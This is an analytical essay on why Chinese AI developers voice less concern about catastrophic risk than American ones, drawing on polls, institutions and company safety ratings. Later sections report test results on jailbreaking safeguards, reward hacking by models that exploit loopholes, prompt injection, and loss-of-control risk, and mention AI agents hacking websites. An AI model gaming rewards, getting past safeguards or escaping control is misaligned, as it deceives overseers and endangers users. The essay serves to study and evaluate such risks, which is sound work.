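Surveys find that the general public is much more optimistic about AI in China than in the West. Gallup interviewed at least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries for a poll conducted with Microsoft. More than 90% of respondents in China and Vietnam believed AI would mostly make daily life better, while only 36% of Americans saw it as mostly helpful (Cave, *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*). Optimism outweighed concern across the 37 countries as a whole (Diego-Rosell, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, Gallup, 2026), but people in the Western countries were unusually worried.

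The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 59% agreed that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. In China the share had risen nine points from 78% in 2022, to about 87%. Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI, and fewer than half in either country said it made them nervous.

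These questions concern products and daily life, so the answers provide little evidence about views on catastrophe, since a person can love a translation app and still fear superintelligence. The respondents also aren't AI developers. But the surveys help test whether Chinese optimism comes from Chinese tradition, because other optimistic countries have very different traditions.

People in Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Nigeria are optimistic about AI, although the first two countries have Muslim majorities, Thailand is mostly Buddhist, and Nigerians are mainly Christian or Muslim. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found a similar pattern when they surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024. BusinessWorld's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* reports that people in emerging economies were more willing to trust AI than those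 in advanced ones. The survey was online, so respondents in some poorer countries were more urban and educated than the population. However, Stanford HAI notes that the differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education.

Economic prospects look like a better explanation. In Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), the countries where people are most excited about AI tend to be those where most expect it to help the economy, such as Thailand and Indonesia. The link may be partly circular, since people who like AI will expect good things from it.

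Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) compares 36 countries, not including China, by income. The median share of people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years was 55% in high-income countries and 36% in middle-income ones. The median share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 40% in high-income countries and 31% in middle-income ones. This general concern was much less closely related to income than fears about jobs were.

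Income and growth don't explain attitudes to AI in several countries. Singapore and Israel are rich and optimistic about AI. Thailand's economy has grown slowly for years by regional standards, yet Thais are among the most excited about AI. India's economy is growing fast, but nervousness about AI rose there by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the most of any country in the Ipsos survey.

South Korea is weak evidence for either culture or wealth as the explanation, because its survey results conflict. In Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), around seven in ten South Koreans or more expected AI to cost jobs, as in Australia and the United States. Since South Korea has a strong Confucian heritage, this similarity seems to favour wealth. But Stanford HAI reports a 2025 survey in which more than 60% of South Koreans expected AI to create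 more jobs than it eliminated. Opinion may have swung sharply within a year, but a difference in question wording is more likely.

Trust in government may also matter. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, while 81% of Singaporeans trusted theirs. People who expect the authorities to deal with any harm have less reason to worry about it themselves.

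### The appeal to Confucius

Kevin Xu calls the researchers' habit of leaving safety to the government "quintessentially Confucian in some ways". In the *Analects*, Confucius does advise people not to discuss the policies of an office they do not hold. An engineer who had absorbed that principle might leave catastrophic risk to officials without giving it much thought.

The same tradition also gave Confucian scholars a duty to criticize a ruler who was going wrong. The eleventh-century statesman Fan Zhongyan wrote, in a passage that Chinese pupils still study, that one should be the first to worry about the world's troubles. By that standard, educated people should have been the first to warn about AI. Because the tradition can encourage either silence or warnings, it does not explain why Chinese engineers are silent.

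In July 2026, Labenz looked for Confucian influence and found very little. He asked people in China whether anyone was working on a Confucian counterpart to the constitution in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Nobody could point him to one. A professor told him that their generation probably knew less about traditional philosophy than any other in Chinese history. "We're all engineers," the professor said. "None of us really studied philosophy."

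The professor was talking about how to train AI, not about why engineers seldom warn of catastrophe. People can also pick up habits of deference without reading Confucius, just as Americans can insist on their rights without reading John Locke. But if the influence works only through unspoken habits, it is hard to distinguish from the effects of schooling, censorship or a junior position. Kevin Xu's own main explanation is political. He thinks ordinary researchers in China see no point in spending time on worries about AI's effect on society because they have no productive way to act on them, which would be a sensible response in any culture.

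### Why some Americans worried so early

Labenz also asked a professor who has published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues compared their "p(doom)" over lunch, meaning their personal estimates of the chance that AI will lead to catastrophe. The professor said no and asked, out of curiosity, whether Americans did.

The habit of thinking about catastrophic risk from AI belongs to a small community of writers, researchers and donors rather than to most Americans. The community's ideas reached some founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic before they had built a powerful system. These ideas go back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In the 2000s, Eliezer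 Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, developed detailed arguments that such a machine might destroy humanity.

Shane Legg, a New Zealander who co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis. In 2011 he called AI his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and one of DeepMind's early investors, had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky. At the end of 2013, DeepMind's showpiece was still a program that played old Atari video games.

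Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* influenced two of OpenAI's founders. Elon Musk recommended it in August 2014 and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman recommended it in his 2015 essay on the threat from superhuman AI. The two men and others founded OpenAI that December, partly because they did not want Google, which had bought DeepMind, to control the technology alone.

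Altman singled out Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, when he thanked the people who had read drafts of his essay on the subject. Amodei was then working for the Chinese company Baidu in its Silicon Valley laboratory. Andrew Ng, who led Baidu's research, said that spring that he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Both men could see the same systems. In 2016, Amodei and several other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of its main examples was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that was the quickest way to do its job.

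This history is hard to explain by capability alone. If building powerful systems made developers worried, people whose best programs played Atari should have been among the least worried. Capability explains Anthropic somewhat better, because its founders left OpenAI after the company built GPT-3, which gave them a good idea of what larger models might do. But Amodei had already been working on safety for years.

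Defenders of the capability account can say that forecasts matter more than existing systems. Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, and Ng's joke about Mars implied that the danger was very far off. This is a good reply, but everyone could see the same feeble systems in 2011, so the differences in forecasts must have come largely from what people had read and whom they argued with. A person's intellectual surroundings can therefore affect their forecast of AI capability as well as their estimate of how dangerous capable AI would be if it were built.

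Values can also affect how much weight people give to a catastrophe. Bostrom argued that the loss from extinction includes the lives of everyone who might have lived later, as well as those of everyone alive at the time. A founder who accepts this will give extinction far more weight than one who counts only the people alive today. Of all the evidence about values, this is the clearest case of a stated moral view that would make someone more concerned without changing their estimate of the odds.

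Fear of AI also helped determine who built the leading American companies. OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders later wanted a safer alternative to OpenAI. If the most capable companies are also among the most worried, one reason may be that worried people started them. Many Chinese companies had other motives. According to Lambert, the food delivery company Meituan and the electronics maker Xiaomi are building their own models because they want to control a technology their future products will depend on.

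Calling this early concern American culture would be misleading, because Legg, Bostrom and Tallinn came from New Zealand, Sweden and Estonia, and many researchers in Silicon Valley, including Ng, did not share it. But the community did rely on nonprofits, which Labenz considers an American strength. He says that essentially the whole Western field of AI safety grew out of nonprofits, where a few unusual people could persuade one wealthy patron to support an unpopular idea for a decade. He found no such sector in China, where the people who study AI safety mostly work in universities and follow ordinary academic careers. A Chinese student who read Bostrom in 2014 and was convinced would have had far fewer places to pursue the idea.

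## The case that institutions decide who worries in public

A Chinese engineer who privately believes that AI could escape human control still has to decide whether to say so, and to whom. On the institutional view, such decisions account for much of the difference between countries. Developers in China and the United States may expect similar capabilities, see similar dangers and care about them equally, but face different rules about whose job it is to raise the alarm. Where that job belongs to someone else, developers' public silence doesn't show how worried they are.

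### Who gets to define the future

In *Mandate of AI*, Afra Wang argues that every society decides who may define the future long before it decides who builds it. In Silicon Valley, the industry defines it, especially its richest leaders. In China, the state does, and AI companies are one of its instruments. Wang describes an unspoken social contract in which the companies build AI and the state decides what it is for. Under this contract, questions about job losses, inequality and what AI means for human life belong to the state and the academic institutions it funds.

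Wang offers this as a rival to Lambert's account of humble engineers. She agrees that the researchers they met seldom think about long-term social risks, but she considers "Chinese engineering temperament" an essentialist explanation. If Lambert is right, Chinese engineers who move to California should keep that temperament, but if Wang is right, the bargain between companies and the Chinese state should influence them much less there.

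The state can hold companies to the bargain. Shortly before Wang's tour, regulators blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a startup with Chinese origins that makes AI agents. DeepSeek had just taken money from a state fund originally set up to finance the chip industry. One founder told the visitors that his company has to buy Huawei's chips but doesn't use them. If a company will buy chips it doesn't want in order to satisfy the authorities, its behaviour is a poor guide to what its staff think, and their silence about risk may be too.

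American executives are freer to criticise political institutions in public. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares these institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The head of a Chinese company would take a risk by publishing something similar about Beijing. Labenz recalls in *The Cognitive Revolution* that Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, was out of favour for a while after he criticised the government's financial regulation.

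Kevin Xu's explanation in Interconnected is that ordinary Chinese researchers have no productive way to act on their worries. It does not depend on fear of punishment. Western researchers can publicise their concerns or lobby lawmakers, and they live in democracies where this sometimes works. The researchers Wang describes think the large questions are somebody else's responsibility, while those Xu describes think they could not influence the answers. If Beijing invited engineers to help write its rules on loss of control, the researchers in Xu's account should start voicing opinions quite quickly, but those in Wang's might still leave the matter to officials.

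The founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all said publicly that they are building towards AGI. Wang's account has to explain why the state has not stopped them from making such a large claim about the future. Perhaps the contract permits ambition, which serves the state's plans, and discourages only worry. But Chinese leaders now warn of loss of control themselves, so an executive who did the same would be repeating official policy. If institutions explain the executives' silence, it must be because the executives consider such warnings the government's business.

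### Companies and their regulator

Chinese companies do have officials they can tell about their concerns. They deal most with the Cyberspace Administration of China, and Labenz gathered from company staff in July 2026 that they are in touch with the government at least weekly, and in some cases perhaps daily.

A company that wants to launch its first AI service gives the provincial authorities access to it, often just by sending them a key to the software. If the service passes their tests, the national regulator reviews it and adds it to a public register. Later versions usually get a lighter review, though Labenz could not find out what triggers a full one. In 2023 the government held back some chatbots for about six months while it worked out its standards. Companies also have some influence over the rules. When a draft required AI systems to give accurate answers, companies explained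 that they could not guarantee this, and the government relaxed the requirement.

A worried Chinese company can raise a danger in its next conversation with the regulator, and no outsider will hear about it. An American company that wants stricter rules has to persuade Congress and the public, so its worries end up in essays and interviews. Even if both companies were equally concerned, a count of public warnings would show a large difference between them.

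However, frequent contact does not show what the two sides discuss. Labenz thinks the 2023 delay probably had a lot to do with politically sensitive content. Catastrophic risk may come up more often now. Reuters reports that guidelines from May 2026 require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by AI agents. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" among the risks. A draft cybercrime law from January would make AI companies watch for and report users who generate malicious code in bulk. Labenz suggests that such monitoring might have stopped some of the break-ins by American models, but notes that the draft may still change.

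Leaving worry to the regulator is also risky, because the companies know their models best and the regulator depends on what they tell it or what it can find in its own tests. If engineers assume officials are watching for loss of control, while officials assume engineers would report any sign of it, nobody may be looking. China's standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but according to Reuters, Beijing, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies.

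### Universities in place of charities

Labenz attributes the near-absence of AI safety nonprofits in China partly to the rules. Nonprofits there face a heavier approval process than in the United States and are expected to provide a conventional service, such as help with an obvious social problem. They cannot campaign politically, and donors prefer causes that everyone already agrees on.

In China, universities do most of the AI safety research. Concordia AI counts 50 to 60 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety, while Labenz guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred. Concordia also shows that independent criticism is possible in China, since it publishes its unflattering ratings of Chinese models in Chinese as well as English.

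Unlike the people who first raised the alarm in the West, professors have built their careers step by step and have reasons not to seem strange, so they write more about reliability and protecting children than about unlikely disasters. The professor who was surprised that Americans compare their p(doom) also told Labenz that his colleagues do not really read *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario of runaway AI. They consider it too political because the story includes rivalry between the United States and China.

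Institutions influence what people study as well as who speaks. If universities rarely reward research related to human extinction, a student may never encounter a serious argument about it. Over many years, a rule about who may voice concern could change how concerned people actually are. This makes the institutional explanation harder to separate from the one based on ideas.

American employees can also resign publicly. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and said the industry was gambling with people's lives. He could expect newspapers to report his resignation and safety organisations to take an interest. A Chinese researcher who resigned over the same fear would have far fewer places to voice it, and foreigners might never learn why.

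### The Seoul commitments

At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would assess severe risks from their models and which risks they would consider intolerable. Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed at the summit, and two other Chinese startups, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba did not sign, so the pledge did not require them to publish a framework.

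Labenz says that the Chinese signatories never produced the frameworks, and he considers this a real failure. He criticizes them as a group without naming any, so his claim is weaker evidence about any one company. Z.ai, for instance, withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk. If his claim is true of Z.ai, the company did this without having published a rule for when to withhold weights.

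His best guess is that both sides think setting standards is the government's job, so a company that published its own might seem to be overstepping, or even disrespectful. Other evidence gives this some support. The Chinese developer who was trying to stop an agent from hacking websites said that the team had written its own safety framework, so at least one company had such rules and used them internally. Concordia also found that five of ten major Chinese companies had recently published a safety evaluation alongside a model, though not with every release. Publishing a framework comes closer to doing the regulator's job than publishing an evaluation does, because the company is declaring what level of risk is acceptable rather than reporting how its model did.

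The timing fits this explanation poorly. The government was already reviewing AI services in 2023, so if it was improper for a company to set its own standards, it was already improper when the companies signed in May 2024. They may have signed for the international standing and then found that nobody in their own country was asking for the document.

Lack of money and time could also explain the missing frameworks. All three signatories are startups, and Labenz found that startups do less safety work than established companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Ant Group, since most startups are racing to catch up. If Alibaba and Tencent voluntarily published full frameworks, lack of money and time would be the better explanation for the startups' failure to do so. If the established companies also published test results but no thresholds, Labenz's guess would look stronger.

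Labenz adds that Anthropic published a detailed policy committing it to specific steps if its models reached specific levels of danger, and later abandoned many of those commitments. A published framework therefore does not guarantee restraint, but this one at least let outsiders see what Anthropic had promised and complain when the promises changed.

### Who gains from a warning

American institutions can also distort what people hear by rewarding companies that sound worried. Many critics have said this about *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay in which Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, with staff badges and the right to publish unfavourable findings. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and those countries to negotiate with authoritarian governments.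 Admitting evaluators is a serious step but doesn't slow development, and Infobae points out that it is the only one of these proposals Anthropic committed itself to.

The China Daily editorial called the appeal a "coordinated play". It alleged that the appeal was meant to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*). A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (reported in The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026).

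Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) notes that the essay appeared a day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares, at a valuation of around $2 trillion. The company had also signed contracts for enormous amounts of computing power, which is hard to reconcile with slowing down. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies could afford audits and safety tests, while later entrants would struggle to.

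There is less evidence that the executives coordinated. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman agreed with the general idea and promised to admit evaluators, and Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right."

The complaint that Amodei's plan puts American interests first is much stronger. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger", and he supported export controls on chips and tougher measures against distillation. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that he asks the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China. The column draws on a preprint that models a race between two countries. In the scenario that, according to the column, matches Amodei's assumptions, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. In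 the model, the way out is for the follower to see catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply does not achieve that. If so, Amodei needs Chinese developers to believe his warnings, and he made this harder by attaching the warnings to export controls.

China Daily also complained of a global safety framework "that excludes China", in an editorial quoted in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The complaint is only half right, because Amodei would leave China out of the agreement among companies but then wants to negotiate with Beijing over measures ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese commentators go further and say that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse to are both trying to contain China. If both positions count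 as containment, almost nothing an American could say would be evidence against the theory.

Critics outside China suspect Amodei's motives too, but they disagree about what he is after. David Sacks called the proposal regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to protect itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies and so protect Anthropic. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* welcomes the warning but suspects that he wants an industry-run body to head off government regulation. Both suspicions can be right only if the rules he wants would be hard on newcomers and easy on Anthropic.

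In a second essay on the subject in late November, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its lead, for its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. In a post that Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. That delay is not trivial, since it is about a fifth of the average American lead over China. But the six-week figure comes from the company, and customers will also pay for better security.

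The commercial motive cannot explain where the concern came from, since Altman and Amodei were both writing about the dangers of AI before they had anything to sell. Coxon's resignation is also hard to explain as marketing. Self-interest may still explain when the companies issue their warnings and which remedies they choose. Sounding responsible also helps the companies hire. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of its safety practices, and that he asks new recruits to give this reason to the companies they turned down.

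Other American companies have found it more profitable to play the danger down. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a campaign against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before companies released powerful models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the campaign's website, which carried a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration on AI policy. American companies can therefore profit from either stressing the danger or playing it down, and they choose whichever suits them.

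Chinese state newspapers have interests of their own. The Global Times boasts that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, and a slowdown on American terms could threaten that success. The newspapers' hostility may also make it riskier for Chinese engineers to agree with the Americans in public. Labenz heard that some people in China regard AI safety as a Western psychological operation to hold the country back, though he met nobody who seemed to believe it.

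American rhetoric adds to the problem. In July 2025, the White House published an AI plan that opened by describing a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai at the time. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting there said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

### How to detect concern that people do not voice

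Private conversations offer some evidence that Chinese developers worry more than they say in public. One large technology company brought its general counsel, its head of AI security and other senior staff to meet Labenz and several other visitors. By his account, the staff almost pounded the table while insisting that they cared about catastrophic risks such as chemical and biological weapons. That is far more emphatic than most public statements by Chinese companies. But the executives were speaking to foreigners interested in AI safety and may have wanted to make a good impression.

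Anonymous surveys reduce that temptation, and some already reach people close to the developers. The 2023 survey of AI researchers found a higher median estimate of extinction risk among those with first degrees from Asia than among those from North America or Europe, as one would expect if Asian researchers are worried but rarely say so in public. The students at Tsinghua and Peking University were much less likely than American adults to see AI as a threat to humanity, which is evidence against this explanation, though they may have answered cautiously. Neither survey isolates people who work at China's leading AI companies.

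A list experiment would protect employees better because they don't reveal which statements they accept. Researchers show half of the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four and a sensitive fifth, such as "AI could one day escape human control and kill most people." If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 30% accept the fifth. If only 10% accept it when asked openly, about 20% believe it but won't say so.

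The method's weakness is that it needs many respondents. If answers within each group typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error is roughly nine percentage points with 1,000 respondents in each group and 28 points with 100. Researchers would probably have to survey several Chinese companies together. The same experiment in San Francisco could show whether some Americans claim to be more worried than they are.

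People who move between countries provide another test. If institutions keep Chinese researchers quiet, those who move to California should speak up soon after they arrive, while their anonymous answers stay much the same. If the difference lies in their beliefs, their public statements and anonymous answers should both change slowly as they get to know new colleagues. One founder complained to Wang's group that the best talent was still leaving China, so there are people to study. There is also movement in the other direction. A European professor on the founding board of Tsinghua's safety hub is relocating to Beijing. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who leave may already have disagreed with those who stay, and a researcher with parents in China may remain careful abroad.

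A company's spending on safety is harder to fake than its public statements. Kevin Xu's figures show how some Chinese labs divide their chips between research and training, but not how much of the research share goes to safety. A useful measure of safety spending would exclude censorship and anything else the regulator requires, since a company has to pay for those whatever its staff believe. Spending on controlling its AI agents beyond those requirements would be better evidence of concern, although the company would need some of that spending just to make its product work.

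## Whether concern follows capability across companies and countries

By the summer of 2026, several organisations had rated enough developers to compare them directly. If developers worry because of what their systems can do, or what they expect AI to do soon, those further behind the frontier should be less concerned, whatever their country. An American company behind the frontier should be about as concerned as a Chinese company equally far behind. If values or institutions matter more, companies from the same country should have similar levels of concern however far behind they are, and an American company behind the frontier should resemble Anthropic more than DeepSeek. The separability view predicts neither pattern, since a developer can hold it at any distance from the frontier.

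Evidence from Chinese companies alone can't show whether a developer's concern depends on its capability or its country, because every Chinese company trails the leading developers. The most useful cases are American companies that trail OpenAI and Anthropic, and developers in other democracies.

### Safety grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers five American companies, three Chinese ones and Mistral. The institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, safety tests, news reports and a survey. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, then graded the companies in six areas. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

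| Company | Country | Overall score | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 (C+) | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 (C) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US and UK | 2.01 (C) | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 (D+) | D− | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 (D−) | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 (D−) | C− | F |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | US | 0.65 (F) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 (F) | D− | F |
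| Mistral | France | 0.33 (F) | F | F |

"Current harms" covers a model's results on safety tests, the strength of its safeguards, and the company's record on incidents and military work. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The American companies' scores span two points, and the Chinese companies' scores span 0.4. Across these eight companies, nationality accounts for about 43% of the variation in scores, differences among the American companies for 54%, and differences among the Chinese companies for 2%. So the prediction that companies from the same country resemble each other holds for China but not for the United States.

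Defenders of the institutional account could say they would expect this, because American institutions let each company's leaders do as they like, while Chinese institutions push every company towards the same behaviour. But the three Chinese companies are also close in capability, so their similar scores fit the capability account equally well.

The index also partly measures willingness to publish. Companies gain credit for answering the institute's survey, publishing a safety framework, and endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the survey. The institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese regulation so they would not judge Chinese companies by American habits, but the experts still could not grade work that companies did not disclose. If the institutional account is right and Chinese companies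 leave standards to the government, they will score badly even if their engineers are careful.

### Setting OpenAI and Anthropic aside

Nathan Labenz argues in The Cognitive Revolution that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the reported difference in safety between American and Chinese companies. Without those two, he says, the other American companies would have only a slim edge. The claim reflects well on Anthropic, which sponsored the episode, so it needs checking against other people's measurements.

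The index supports him only in part. The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a difference of 1.04 points. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the American average falls to 1.33 and the difference to 0.59, still more than half the original. Excluding Google DeepMind as well reduces the difference to about 0.25 points, but leaves only Meta and xAI to represent the United States.

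However, Labenz was talking mainly about safeguards against misuse, and the closest area in the index is current harms, where the Chinese companies average about 1.4 and the three remaining American companies about 0.9. The Americans' overall lead comes from other areas, above all risk assessment. Google DeepMind got a C+ there, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, while all three Chinese companies failed. Companies earn credit in that area for testing models for dangerous abilities, letting outsiders test them and disclosing how the tests were done. The index therefore supports Labenz's claim well on how models behave in use, but poorly on what companies test and publish.

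Concordia AI, which produces the ratings, is based in Beijing and has no obvious reason to favor American companies. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, dates the second version of its monitoring platform to 19 July 2026. That version, which Labenz used, includes 47 models and covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Where possible, Concordia tests the service a company sells rather than the bare model, so the results reflect at least some of the company's filters.

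An earlier edition, from the third quarter of 2025, fits Labenz's claim even better. In Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk in every area tested. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply in xAI's Grok models. DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models became riskier and then safer again in the other three areas. On a test of 31 ways to get around a model's safeguards, only GPT and Claude models consistently scored above 80.

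That edition also found open-weight and closed models about equally safe, except in biology. By July 2026, Labenz was reading the newer charts as showing the closed models ahead. The closed models may have improved faster, but the change may also be partly due to the tests for manipulation that the newer edition added.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four American models more directly. Researchers ran the same attacks on each model and estimated the cost of finding a "universal" attack, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemistry or hacking. They found none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, finding one cost less than $300 per model. FAR.AI tested only a fixed set of attacks, so the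 two more resistant models may still have weaknesses.

The leaderboard includes no Chinese models, so it supports only the American half of Labenz's claim. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says his team has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model, but the team is still working out how to rank such models fairly.

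iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a newer set of tests of how models behave as agents. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, published the results in December 2026. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates, including 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for two Claude models. The rate was 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, as were those from the American company Nvidia.

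The ranking was different on a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 models resisted it best, and Anthropic's were close behind. Google can evidently build strong protections, so its weaknesses elsewhere probably don't come from a lack of skill. FAR.AI draws the same conclusion from its own results and calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology".

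These tests measure models, and a safe model is only indirect evidence that its developer worries about catastrophic risk. A company may also make its model safe because customers pay for agents that don't cheat. Still, four groups using different methods all put OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of most or all of the other American companies they rated. It would be hard to explain this difference among American companies by American culture.

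### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is at or near the frontier, and its founders discussed the dangers of superintelligence before they had a powerful system. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed the option of a slowdown, but all three companies say that several well-funded developers, including Chinese ones, would have to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. No company has promised to go first. The institute's experts could not tell who inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

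Elon Musk's xAI is the clearest case of a gap between words and actions. Musk has warned about AI since 2014 and supported Amodei's call in September 2026 to pace the frontier. In July, the institute had reported no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and found that nothing connected the danger thresholds in its safety policy to decisions about releasing a model. Musk's statements would place xAI among the most concerned developers in the world, but it would be among the least concerned by the index, where it fell from fourth place to seventh in half a year.

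Meta is better evidence for the capability account. Labenz, who briefly worked as an outside tester for the company, thinks it reasoned like a follower when it released the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3. It was about a year behind, so other companies' models of similar ability had already been public for a year without causing a disaster. This is the added-risk argument, from an American company with plenty of chips and no Chinese regulator. But it is Labenz's reconstruction of what Meta's staff told themselves, and he offers no document to support it.

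Meta has since moved from sixth to fourth. The institute attributes the rise to a more detailed safety framework and rewards for outsiders who report flaws that could lead to catastrophe. A company's position can change within months, faster than national values usually change.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

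The retreat is some evidence against the view that companies become more careful when they see danger. It happened while these companies were building the most capable models in the world, including Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. But Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, so it may have become both more worried and less willing to bind itself. The two are consistent if a company fears a rival's AI more than its own.

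### Differences within China

AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro were both four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, so if concern follows capability, the two companies should be similarly concerned. But Z.ai answered the institute's survey and later delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. DeepSeek didn't answer, and according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, it was conspicuously absent when Chinese companies renewed their joint safety commitments in July 2025. Both companies are startups under the same regulator, so the difference may be due to a few people's choices.

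Moonshot, the most capable Chinese company, does not appear to be more careful about safety than Z.ai. In tests by NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. But Moonshot's models were also among the worst for reward hacking, and its technicians had called safety research "overrated" a few months earlier.

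The most visible work on catastrophic risk in China comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which isn't competing to build the most advanced models. It has computing power and engineers, but it doesn't depend on selling a chatbot for income. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI that sorts models into three zones. Green-zone models can go into routine use with monitoring, yellow-zone models need stronger protections, and developers should suspend release, development or both for red-zone models. The laboratory also published test results for its own and other developers' models.

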